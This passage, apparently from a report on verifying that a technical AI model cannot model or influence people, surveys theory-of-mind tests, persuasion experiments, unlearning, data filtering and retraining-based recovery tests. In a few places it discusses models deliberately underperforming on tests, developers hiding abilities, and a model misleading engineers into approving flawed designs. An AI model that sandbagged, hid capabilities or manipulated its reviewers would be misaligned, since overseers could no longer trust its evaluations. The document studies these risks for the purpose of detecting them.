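The right answer is Elm Avenue. A model that reports where the truck is fails by answering Juniper Lane. But a model that always names the first street in the story would pass, so the test needs a second version, in which Alice watches Bob move the truck and the right answer is Juniper Lane. A model has to get both versions right to show that it responds to what Alice saw. Another version leaves Alice out, and the only question is where the truck is, which checks that the model can follow the story.

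With access to a model's probabilities, researchers can score it without asking a question. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 41 open models passages that stop just before the last word, such as "John looks for the book in the". They then compared how probable each model rated the old and new locations:

log-odds = log *p*(old location) − log *p*(new location)

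A positive value is correct if John missed the move, and a negative one if he saw it. The 192 passages came from 12 scenarios and varied in whether John saw the move, whether the last sentence mentioned his beliefs, and which of the two places appeared first.

### Where models stand

Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to what the character knew. The best got 74.5% of the passages right, compared with 82.7% for people and 50% for guessing. The models were fairly small, with at most about 32 billion weights.

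In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) followed two families of models through training. The models succeeded on the tests only late in pretraining, and only if they were both large enough and trained on enough text. Models from the Pythia family, which were trained on about a tenth as much text as the other family, stayed at chance whatever their size. A positive control therefore has to match the technical model in both size and amount of training text.

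Larger models do well on some much harder tests. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the false-belief task. They gave a model a goal, such as making one character believe that a clock is in the cupboard when it isn't, and let it move objects and send characters in and out of rooms. GPT-5 achieved about 80% of the goals and was the only one of six models to beat a group of 40 people recruited online.

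In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one copy plays a chef and the other a botanist, and the words are "oven", "petal", "basil" and "time". If each knows the other's job, "basil" is the best choice because it suits both. If only the chef knows both jobs, they should settle on "petal", since the botanist has no reason to think of cooking. If neither knows the other's job, they should pick "time", which has nothing to do with either job.

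Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice in nearly every game of the first two kinds. It struggled with the last kind unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew. Most of the other 13 models succeeded in only 20% to 30% of games where one player knew more than the other. A common mistake was to treat private knowledge as shared. These rates are rough because the test used only ten scenarios.

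*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 11,117 multiple-choice questions from nine existing benchmarks. GPT-5.6-Luna, which OpenAI released in 2026, averaged 70.9%, while a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 averaged 71.6%. Models surely got better at modelling humans in those three years, so these scores probably depend heavily on other things, such as how a model handles a bare list of options.

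The results also varied between benchmarks. On SimpleToM, whose questions have two options, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 49.7%, no better than guessing. Valen, a model built only to choose between given options, scored 75.1% on the same benchmark but averaged 49.5% overall. An inspector who used only SimpleToM might have concluded that GPT-5.6-Luna had no theory of mind.

### Passing without tracking anyone's beliefs

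High scores can also mislead. In one classic story, someone who can't see inside a bag of popcorn reads its label, "chocolate", and expects chocolate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, which had passed the original version, often failed to recognise that the person would now expect popcorn, apparently because it had learned how such stories usually end.

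*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines what small models learn from training on theory of mind tests. The researchers trained models on 3,200 questions about who believes what. Some models learned by reinforcement, with rewards for correct answers and for writing their reasoning in a set format. Others learned to reproduce the answers. The training questions nested beliefs at most three deep, but the researchers then tested the models on fourth-order questions, which have the form "Where does Ann think Ben thinks Cara thinks Dan thinks the ball is?"

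| Size of model (weights) | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After training on answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 25.2% | 89.3% | 86.2% |
| 3 billion | 27.5% | 88.2% | 92.7% |
| 7 billion | 28.8% | 82.8% | 94.0% |

GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 46.2%. But as reinforcement learning raised the smaller models' scores, their written reasoning deteriorated. The 1.5-billion-weight model's responses became 88% shorter. The smallest models often just repeated the final answer in place of reasoning, whereas a model with 7 billion weights kept track in writing of who had seen what.

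Lu and colleagues suspect that the small models found rules that fit the way the benchmarks generate their stories. Short answers don't prove this, because a model may reason without writing out the steps. But the models also did worse when the same kind of story was written as natural prose. After reinforcement learning, the smallest model scored 93.3% on one benchmark's bare list of events and 72.6% on versions rewritten as fuller narratives. So even passing a false-belief test may be weak evidence of how a model would handle a real person.

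### Persuading people after failing the test

A model can also fail a demanding test of theory of mind and still influence people. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used a persuasion game to test OpenAI's o3 model and human volunteers on "planning theory of mind", the ability to change what someone does by understanding their beliefs and wishes.

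The persuader wants a target to choose proposal A over B and C. In one scenario, each proposal affects AI safety, the speed of AI development and public trust in AI, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, but the target is missing four. The target prefers C given what it knows, and would prefer B if it knew everything. It chooses A only if it learns two particular missing facts and not the other two. The persuader therefore has to find out what the target knows and wants, then reveal some facts and withhold others.

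Guessing rarely works. If a persuader discloses *n* facts at random, with repeats allowed, its chance of winning is

P(win) = (7/9)^*n* × [1 − 2(6/7)^*n* + (5/7)^*n*]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance that both useful ones turn up among the remaining seven. The result peaks at 7.5% when *n* = 6.

In the "revealed" version of the game, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, while in the "hidden" version it had to ask. The first target was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing, and changed its choice only when the disclosed facts justified it. People played the target in the next two experiments, using values the researchers assigned in the second and their own values in the third.

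| Target | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, revealed | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

In the hidden version of the game, where the persuader has to discover the target's mental states, o3 did no better than chance against the program. Human persuaders asked more questions than o3 (6.1 per game compared with 4.7) and disclosed about half as many facts. Yet o3 persuaded human targets at least as well as people did. In the hidden version, its success rate with human targets was far above chance, but its lead over human persuaders was too small to be statistically reliable. The figures for human targets come from only 18 to 62 games each.

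With human targets who had assigned values, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per hidden game and won 51% of those games. Moore and colleagues calculated that o3 would have won 2% if the program had made the choices after the same conversations.

Some of that gap has innocent explanations. People volunteered information about what they wanted. When two proposals looked equally good, the program stuck with its first choice, whereas a person could switch to oblige the persuader and lose nothing. People with assigned values almost never made a worse choice than the program would have. But a persuader could also try to change what people valued. In one conversation, for example, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

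The failure against the program also has several possible causes. Moore and colleagues mention weak planning over several steps, limited working memory, and a poor fit with a partner that never helps. An earlier study by Moore, Cooper and colleagues, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), found a similar pattern with OpenAI's o1-preview, though newer models may do better.

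Whatever the cause, a model that fails a test of theory of mind, claim (b), may still be able to influence people, which is part of claim (c). The finding doesn't carry over directly to a technical model, because o3 learned from a vast amount of persuasive writing that a technical model would lack. But an inspector would still have to test influence separately, with people.

If the model designs things, the inspector could plant known flaws in some of its designs and have engineers review them alongside equally flawed designs from an ordinary optimisation program. If the engineers missed more flaws in the model's designs, the model might have learned what reviewers find convincing. This would test the worry behind the audit argument much more directly than a story about Alice would.

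### Testing a model that reads only code or sequences

A model trained on proofs, code or measurements may not be able to read a story, so the inspector would have to translate the test. A message-passing protocol, a set of rules for how computers exchange data, can have the same structure as the food-truck story. Server A holds a copy of a temperature setting, 20 degrees. Server B changes the setting to 25 and sends A a message. The model is asked what A will report, and the correct answer is 20 if the message is lost and 25 if it arrives. The test can also use a grid in which a moving agent can't see that a wall has appeared, or a card game with hidden hands.

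Sahin and colleagues tried two such translations. In one, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before Bob moves it, and the model has to say which street the picture shows. The other is a short Python program. If `b` is a copy of the list `a`, it keeps its old contents when `a` changes, but if `b` is only a second name for `a`, it changes too. They ran all three tasks on Qwen2.5-14B, an open chatbot, and measured how much the answer depended on each of its attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another.

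Mostly the same attention heads detected an outdated belief, an outdated photograph and, in the code task, an outdated copy. Across all heads, the pattern for beliefs correlated at 0.90 with the pattern for code and at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs. Adding a signal taken from the code task shifted the model's answers about Alice roughly three-quarters as far as adding one from the belief task. The model seems to solve stories like Alice's with a general mechanism for detecting that a record no longer matches the world, though Sahin and colleagues don't rule out additional parts that deal only with beliefs.

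Programming requires keeping track of outdated copies, so a technical model should pass the server test, and an inspector could not treat its success as evidence that it can model minds. An agreement that banned any model that passes a false-belief test in code would ban useful programming models. Qwen had also learned from text about people, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained only on code would understand Alice's story if someone taught it English.

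Records of human choices would make a better test. The inspector could give the model a person's past choices and payoffs from a bandit task, as a series of numbers, and ask for the next choice. The inspector could then repeat the test in the same format with choices made by a simple learning program. A model that predicts neither may just be unable to handle the format. If it predicts the program well and people badly, its weights probably contain little information about how people choose.

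Models trained on sequences can at least take tests of this general kind. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, gave the same symbolic puzzles to language models and to Evo2, a model trained mainly to predict the next letter of DNA. Both kinds of model improved steadily with more worked examples in the prompt. *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities* (2026) extends the method to models of proteins and images. Its tests use strings of eight ones and zeros, written in each model's own alphabet. For a DNA model, one randomly chosen letter stands for 1 and another for 0.

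These puzzles are far simpler than predicting a person. The improvement with examples also makes the results harder to interpret, because a model that predicts people's choices after 200 examples may have learned to do so from the prompt. An inspector should therefore report how the score rises with the number of examples. Success with very few examples would suggest that the weights already contained the knowledge.

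### When the format causes the failure

Even when a model handles two formats well, a failure in one may not predict a failure in the other. Slater and colleagues also turned each of their goals into a set of ordinary questions about a story in which the goal had come about. GPT-5 got at least one question wrong for 102 of the 440 goals involving false beliefs. When it had to act, it achieved 74 of those 102 goals (73%), not much below its success rate on all 440, so its failures on the questions were almost useless for predicting which goals it could achieve.

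The wording of a test also affects the results. At the end of the first stage of pretraining, the two best models that Rivière and colleagues followed recognised false beliefs more often than chance when the last sentence said that a character "thinks" the object is somewhere, but less often than chance when it said that the character "looks for" it. Trott and colleagues found that "thinks" pushes people towards false-belief answers by a similar amount. A test written in code contains no such verb to help or mislead the model.

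An inspector can use a general model that passes the English version of a test as the positive control for a translated version. If that model also passes the translation, the inspector can teach the technical model the format, through worked examples or fine-tuning, using only questions that involve no person or agent. If the technical model still fails, that is stronger evidence that it lacks the capacity to model humans, though a capable model may also deliberately underperform.

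### The inability argument

Engineers in several industries present evidence in a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe how AI developers could do the same. Their simplest form is the inability argument, which holds that a system couldn't cause a given harm in any realistic setting, even with no safeguards. It depends on four main premises:

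1. Coverage: a red team, whose members play the attacker, has looked for ways to cause the harm, and is about as good at finding them as the system or its users would be.
2. Proxy tasks: the team has designed safe test tasks that the system would have to manage before it could carry out any of those plans.
3. Elicitation: the system fails the tasks even after fine-tuning, and fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if the system had it.
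4. Stability: the system will remain incapable for as long as it is in use.

The premise about proxy tasks is probably the weakest for human modelling. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to cyberattacks. To show that a model can't help a novice attack critical infrastructure, it proposes testing whether the model can find and exploit flaws in practice software. Such an attack needs those skills, so failing the tests is evidence that the model can't help, provided that the exercises resemble real systems. Nobody has identified a comparable skill that every kind of manipulation needs. o3 persuaded people without showing the planning form of theory of mind, which weakens the case for false-belief reasoning as a candidate.

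Behavioural tests also have weak coverage. Goemans and colleagues distinguish between conventional attacks, which developers can list from experience, and novel ones, which developers may not foresee. For novel attacks, they rely on monitoring after release and a response plan. A technical model that misled its own engineers would be a novel case. Monitoring might not catch it, since the main sign would be engineers approving a bad design for reasons they found convincing.

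Clymer and colleagues consider fine-tuning on human demonstrations the best available method of elicitation. They warn that it can fail if the examples are too few or too alike, or if the model would do the task differently from the demonstrators. Tests for human modelling also face the opposite problem, because fine-tuning can create the ability that the inspector is looking for. Lu and colleagues raised a tiny model's score from 24% to 86% by training it on 3,200 questions.

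Stability is the easiest premise to defend, as long as the developer keeps the weights fixed and secure. It fails if the model keeps learning from its users. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a system that trains on hundreds of conversations with biology professors and works out weapon-making steps it didn't know before. Training a technical model on its engineers' corrections would carry the same risk. The premise also fails if the weights become public, because anyone could then train the model further and nobody could withdraw it.

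Clymer and colleagues expect inability arguments to stop working for systems that can automate half of all cognitive work, since those systems would probably have some dangerous abilities. A technical model is meant to be an exception. They also advise developers to show a margin of safety by testing the system on easier versions of a dangerous task, to see how far it is from being able to do the dangerous task itself.

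That requires a scale on which the harder steps are harder for the model. The depth of nested beliefs was not such a scale for the smallest model that Lu and colleagues trained. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 85.8% on fourth-order questions but only 70.8% on a set that mixed them with easier ones. The fourth-order stories came from the same generator as much of its training data, which may explain the difference. The share of planted flaws that reviewers miss would be a more useful scale, because it measures the harm itself.

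## Retraining the model to see what was already there

Fine-tuning can create the ability an inspector is looking for, but an inspector who never fine-tunes may miss an ability the developer has hidden. Retraining can still be useful if the inspector trains the model briefly on the missing subject and measures how fast it improves. A model that once learned about people should improve faster than one that never did, just as someone who has forgotten their school French relearns it faster than a beginner learns it.

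Fast learning is weak evidence by itself that the ability was already there. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates elicitation, which makes behaviour already within a model's reach more likely, from creation, which extends that reach. The usual training methods can do either. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a latent ability and a model without it can score the same before training, and both scores can rise with more data. If a technical model answers 60% of questions about people correctly after 500 examples, the inspector needs to know how a model that started with no knowledge of people would have scored after the same 500.

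### Training on something else

One way to avoid teaching the subject is to train the model on other material. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, applied two unlearning methods to two chatbots and tested them on biology. With one method, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 70% to 12%. Training it on general web text then raised its accuracy to 71%. In most cases 100 training steps were enough. General web text contains some biology, but surely not enough in 100 steps to teach the subject, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Much of the original fall came from the model not answering, and when it did choose an answer, it was right 57% of the time.

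An inspector could not retrain a technical model on web text, because web text is full of material about people. Chemistry or code would be safer. If the model's score on questions about people rose after further training on chemistry, it probably had the ability before. If the score stayed flat, the developer might still have hidden the ability in a way that training on chemistry doesn't undo.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

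Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to retrain on the subject itself. It relies on facts that nobody can guess from one another:

1. The tester collects facts that the model is supposed to have lost, such as the years of major events in the 20th century.
2. The tester splits them at random into a training set, *T*, and a held-out set, *V*.
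3. The tester fine-tunes the model on *T*.
4. The tester asks about *V*.

The facts in *V* can't be inferred from those in *T*, so if a model answers questions about *V* correctly after training on *T*, the answers must have been in its weights before that training. Training on *T* only made the model output them.

Deeb and Roger also give an exact definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a developer has really removed that fact, the weights should be no different from what they would have been had the year been 1949. In symbols, if *Y* is the answer and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning, the mutual information *I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) should be zero. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so they use accuracy on *V* as an estimate:

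recovery rate = accuracy on *V* of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy on *V* of the original model after the same retraining

They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, retraining on 628 facts and holding out 157. For knowledge the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as the unlearning had left the model's other abilities nearly intact.

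The test needs a control because facts that look independent may not be. Deeb and Roger invented names with random birth years, then took a model that had never seen any of them and retrained it on some. Its accuracy on the held-out birth years peaked at 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so retraining on some birth years revealed almost nothing about the others.

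A model can pass this test and still contain the facts. If a developer hid each fact in a different part of the network, uncovering some would not uncover the rest. Deeb and Roger tested a moderately hard case, a model trained to hide some birthdays while still giving others. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%.

They also found that facts added by fine-tuning were easier to suppress than facts from pretraining. Two of the three methods kept the recovery rate for fine-tuned facts below 35%. A positive control made by fine-tuning a technical model on facts about people, then suppressing them, would therefore be a poor substitute for a cheating developer's model, which probably would have learned about people in pretraining. The control should learn about them in pretraining too.

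### Never teaching the subject

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge a model already has, while data filtering is meant to keep the model from ever learning it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues compared the two. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents flagged as related to biological weapons. The stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of documents. They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning on the missing subject.

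The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on Wikipedia text quickly weakened the best of those later safeguards but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Doshi and Stickland's approach had exposed hidden knowledge in unlearned models, so this result is good evidence that the filtered models had none.

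O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 can run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the safeguard would take less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues expected suitable data to be the real obstacle, because the datasets and tests they relied on had cost more than $200,000 to make. A technical model would not have this protection, because text about people is free and plentiful.

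The filtered models could also use the missing knowledge when a prompt supplied it. A technical model that could read English might likewise use a psychology textbook in its prompt, even if its weights lacked that knowledge.

### When filtering is barely better than hiding

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Some of their filters dropped whole documents. Others worked on single tokens, so they could remove a sentence about a catheter from an otherwise harmless article. They expressed the damage as a slowdown, meaning how many times more computation the filtered model used than an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30 times with document filtering and more than 7,000 times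 when each medical token was replaced with a blank. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams.

They also fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched an unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained with medical tokens blanked out needed 13 times as many tokens as an unlearned model, but one trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many. So never teaching a model a subject is not always much more durable than hiding what it learned. This is probably because document filtering leaves behind a lot of medicine scattered through articles on other subjects. Knowledge about biological weapons appears in relatively few documents, which may be why a list of keywords was enough in *Deep Ignorance*. Knowledge about people is scattered much more widely than knowledge about medicine or biological weapons.

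In *DETER*, published in November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical fifth of a corpus and trained models of up to 1 billion weights on the rest. The largest matched an unfiltered model on medical papers after 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, roughly the length of one short book. That is the least retraining needed for recovery in any of these studies. Some of the improvement may not have been medical knowledge. The unfiltered model had no fine-tuning, so the filtered one could catch up partly by learning how medical papers are written. Donoway and colleagues warn that a model learns a task's format quickly, and that this early gain can look like a new ability. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate avoids the problem because both models get the same retraining.

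### Larger models and a disagreement

In an October 2026 study, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins. On viral proteins, unfiltered models improved faster with size than filtered ones, so filtering hurt larger models more. Performance on other proteins hardly changed. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in language models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, as do Rathi and Radford. If the pattern holds for knowledge of people, small experiments will understate what filtering does to a large technical model.

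However, fine-tuning the protein models on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance at every size, using at most 24 exaFLOPs (24 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), or less than $80 of chip time. That figure excludes the cost of finding the data, most of which is public. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so the comparisons between sizes are less certain than they look.

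Maiwald and colleagues also found that larger models need more fine-tuning for recovery, as a share of their pretraining, which contradicts Rathi and Radford's finding that they need less.

Part of the disagreement comes from the denominator, the number of pretraining tokens. Maiwald and colleagues pretrained every model on the same 315 billion tokens. Rathi and Radford followed the usual rule of about 20 tokens per weight, so their largest model had roughly 30 times as much pretraining as their smallest. Even if every model had needed the same number of tokens to recover, the share would have fallen about 30-fold. Glarou and Jaggi also used about 20 tokens per weight. Their results show this effect clearly, and the share in the table follows from that rule.

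| Size of model (weights) | Tokens to recover after filtering alone | The same, per million tokens of pretraining | Tokens to recover after filtering plus suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 58 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 27 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 12 | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 5 | 2.09 million |

With filtering alone, the share fell to less than a tenth while the number of tokens fell by only about a quarter. Because a larger model uses more computation per token, the total computation needed for recovery rose about sevenfold.

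The denominator doesn't explain everything, since the number of tokens itself rose with model size in the protein models. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models learned more from each step but started further behind, and the second effect was stronger. Which effect is stronger may depend on how thorough the filter is. When Glarou and Jaggi blanked out medical tokens instead of dropping documents, the number of tokens needed for recovery rose with model size, from 160,000 to 230,000.

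The rise in the protein models is also uncertain at the largest sizes. Recovering the model with 3 billion weights took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, and recovering the one with 650 million took 4.1 to 4.6. The larger model uses 4.1 times as much computation per token, so it may have needed anywhere from three-quarters to 1.4 times as many tokens. An inspector can't safely extrapolate from small models in either direction.

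### Slow recovery without ignorance

The last column of the table comes from Glarou and Jaggi's main experiment. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added a step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents the filter had removed. At 1 billion weights, recovery then took more than 20 times as many tokens as with filtering alone, and the added steps did little damage to general ability. The advantage was smaller on medical questions. By the end of a longer round of fine-tuning, the model did no worse on them than one trained with medical tokens blanked out.

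This helps anyone who wants an ability to be hard to restore, but slow recovery doesn't prove that a model never saw the subject. The hardest model to retrain had been trained on medical documents to make it worse at them. A dishonest developer could also suppress an ability and then make it slow to relearn. Deeb and Roger tried their test on one method designed to slow fine-tuning, and recovered the knowledge after searching a wider range of training settings.

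Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the opposite inference also fails, because a model can lack all information about a subject and still learn it almost immediately. In their simplest example, the model multiplies an input *x*, which is either 1 or −1, by a single weight *a*. The right answer is *x*. At *a* = 0, the output is always zero and contains no information about the answer. The error is ½(*a* − 1)², and its slope at *a* = 0 is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves *a* to 1 and makes every answer correct.

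Rosati and colleagues then went back to the *Deep Ignorance* models. The same function can be written with many different sets of weights, and some learn faster than others. In its original form, the filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on its training questions after 293 updates, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered one. When the researchers rewrote the filtered model's weights without changing its outputs, it reached 69.3%. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights made it learn more slowly than the original filtered model.

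On questions outside the training set, the rewritten filtered model still scored lower than the original unfiltered one, 54% against 60%. With three runs of each, that gap could be chance. The attack was also far shorter than the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, so it doesn't rule out a lasting effect from filtering. But it shows that the amount of training needed to recover what was filtered out depends partly on the form in which a developer hands over the weights.

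### Recovery cost as a substitute for absence

No retraining test can prove that a model's weights contain nothing about people. But a test can directly measure how much retraining someone would need to give the model the ability to model humans. An agreement could therefore set a minimum for that amount without settling whether the weights already contain something about people.

The inspector would have to try several training methods and several ways of rewriting the weights, then report the fewest resources any of them needed. That figure is an upper bound, because somebody may later find a method that needs less. Negotiators should therefore set the minimum well above the level that worries them.

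To interpret the relearning time, the inspector needs control models. Deeb and Roger point out that this measure has no reliable baseline, since nobody knows how many steps a model that never had the knowledge would take. An earlier study that fine-tuned the genome model Evo 2 had this weakness, because no unfiltered version existed for comparison. The inspector could train two models like the developer's from scratch. The clean control would be trained on the agreed technical corpus alone, and the positive control on that corpus plus a known amount of text about people. The developer's model and both controls would then get the same retraining.

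recovery ratio = tokens the developer's model needs to reach the target ÷ tokens the clean control needs

The target would be the positive control's score after the same retraining, so that learning the format gave no model an advantage. Suppose the clean control needs 200 million tokens to reach it and the developer's model needs 20 million (both figures are invented). The ratio of the developer's model to the control is then 0.1, and the developer's model almost certainly started with more capacity to model people. A ratio near 1 suggests that its weights contained no more information about people than the agreed corpus provides. A ratio far above 1 should also worry the inspector, because it could mean that the developer had trained the model to resist retraining.

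The clean control would still know something about people, since even the agreed corpus would contain traces of them. The inspector can therefore use the ratio to detect material a developer added, but not a corpus that was unsuitable from the start. The inspector has to check the clean control's own recovery cost to detect that. If retraining the control to model humans costs only $80, the agreement is flawed even if every developer complies with it.

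Training controls of the same size could cost more than the developer's own run. Roland and colleagues describe a method that might reduce this cost by training one model with small removable modules, each of which learns from one restricted subject. Removing a module leaves a model that behaves much like one trained without that subject, so a single run could supply both controls. They also use a cheaper retraining test, in which they train each model on the same 512 passages, about half a million tokens, and compare the models' best performance afterwards. They score each model by how far through its training an ordinary model reached the same level. A score of 0.6 means that the retrained model is as good on the subject as the ordinary one was 60% of the way through. One short run gives a score that can be compared between models, but it can't show what an adversary with more resources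 could achieve.

### A held-out test for facts about people

Nobody has run Deeb and Roger's test on a technical model, but much of it would carry over. The inspector would need facts about people, none of which helps a model guess the others. This rules out most of psychology. For example, a model that learns that people fear losses more than they value equal gains can work out much about how they invest. Arbitrary conventions and minor biographical details are better, such as what a hand gesture means in one country, what colour mourners wear in another, or when an obscure composer was born. The inspector should leave out facts about scientists, since a technical corpus may legitimately mention them.

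The inspector would fine-tune the developer's model and the clean control on four-fifths of the facts and test both on the rest. The control's score shows how many of the remaining facts a model can get right by guessing. If the developer's model does clearly better, its weights already contained some of the facts.

Deeb and Roger held out 157 questions for each dataset, which would be too few to detect a small leak. If a model knows 5% of the facts and guesses the rest from four options, it scores 28.75% on average. Distinguishing that from the 25% expected from guessing alone, with an 80% chance of success and a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes about 850 questions.

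Even then, the test covers only whether the model holds facts about people and societies, not whether it can predict or influence anyone.

### Why a skill may come back faster than facts

Deeb and Roger say that their method doesn't extend to capabilities such as coding, because nobody can divide a skill into independent pieces. Theory of mind has the same problem. A model that learns from one story that Alice will look where she left her keys also learns something about every similar story. When it then succeeds on held-out stories, the inspector can't tell whether it already had the skill or acquired it from the training stories.

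Donoway and colleagues explain why a skill can arrive so suddenly. If a model is choosing among 1,024 possible rules, one example that fits only the right rule removes 10 bits of uncertainty about the rule, even if the example's answer is only yes or no. With unrelated facts, the model has to see each one at least once. If examples are drawn at random from 1,000 such facts, it needs about 7,500 examples on average to see them all.

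A technical model may already have most of the components it needs for false-belief reasoning. In Sahin and colleagues' experiment, Qwen detected outdated copies in code and outdated beliefs with largely the same components. If the same is true of a technical model, it might only have to learn that people, like copies, can be out of date, and a handful of examples could be enough. This is speculation, but false-belief reasoning could be the part of human modelling that needs the least retraining to restore.

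Filtering may also be worse at preventing general skills in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. Rathi and Radford note that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up basic French from occasional phrases in English documents. Scattered traces of people's intentions in code comments and lab reports might likewise teach a model some theory of mind.

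An agreement should therefore set separate minimums for how much retraining it takes to restore facts about people, false-belief reasoning and the ability to influence an operator's decisions. For the two skills, the inspector would first teach the format, as in the behavioural tests, and then report how the score rises with the number of examples. If the clean control learned false-belief reasoning from 50 examples, an honest developer could not make that skill hard to restore by filtering alone. The minimum would have to apply to something slower to learn, such as predicting which errors a particular group of engineers will miss.

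## Looking inside the weights

Behavioural tests and retraining tests both evaluate a model by its output. An inspector who has the weights can also study the calculations that produce the output. The inspector can read every weight, but the weights have no labels, and a large model has billions of them.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that an inspector trains on a model's activations, the numbers its layers produce. Suppose the inspector wants to know whether a model represents the fact that Alice's belief about the food truck is out of date. The inspector runs the model on several hundred stories, some with an outdated belief and some without, and records the activations *x* at one point in the network. The probe learns a list of coefficients *w* and a constant *b* that make this formula match the correct labels as closely as possible:

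probability that the belief is outdated = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*))

If the probe also classifies new stories correctly, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to read.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study that trained such probes on two language models with 7 billion weights. The probes could read the main character's belief separately from what was true in the story. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar work on models that process video. The videos show agents moving between rooms, and a closed door blocks an agent's view. In these models, many components from the middle layers onward distinguished correct statements about an agent's belief from incorrect ones.

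A model may contain information it never uses, so researchers also intervene on the activations and watch how the output changes. They can set some activations to zero (ablation), push them in a chosen direction (steering), or replace them with activations from another run (patching). Steering along the probes' directions changed the models' scores on theory of mind tests in both the 2024 study and the video study.

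In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) ran one copy of a model on a negotiation, moved its activations into a second copy, and asked the second copy what each negotiator believed, wanted and intended. Activations from the earliest layers usually gave the most accurate answers, but accuracy for beliefs never exceeded about 28%. Early activations still contain most of the original wording, so the second copy may have worked out the mental states itself. They then trained the early layers to produce activations that led to better answers, and the model's own dialogue in negotiation and persuasion tasks improved. This is some evidence that better internal models of people can make a model more influential.

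### How a model finds what Bob believes

The most detailed account of belief tracking comes from Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They studied Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, using stories with two characters. In one such story, Bob fills a jar with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. When someone asks what Bob believes the jar contains, the model finds the answer in four steps:

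1. It marks each character, object and drink by order of appearance. Bob is the first character, the jar is the first object and beer is the first drink.
2. It copies the marks for Bob and the jar to the position of the word "beer", next to beer's own mark.
3. The question mentions Bob and the jar, so copies of their marks also reach the end of the prompt. Attention heads match these with the copies stored at "beer" and bring back the mark for "first drink".
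4. Between layers 52 and 56, attention heads use that mark to find the first drink and bring back the word "beer".

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 "lookbacks". The model uses another lookback when the story includes a statement that one character can see the other. It attaches a mark to the sentence "Carla can observe Bob's actions" and later uses the mark to fetch information about Bob, so it can answer that Carla also knows about the beer.

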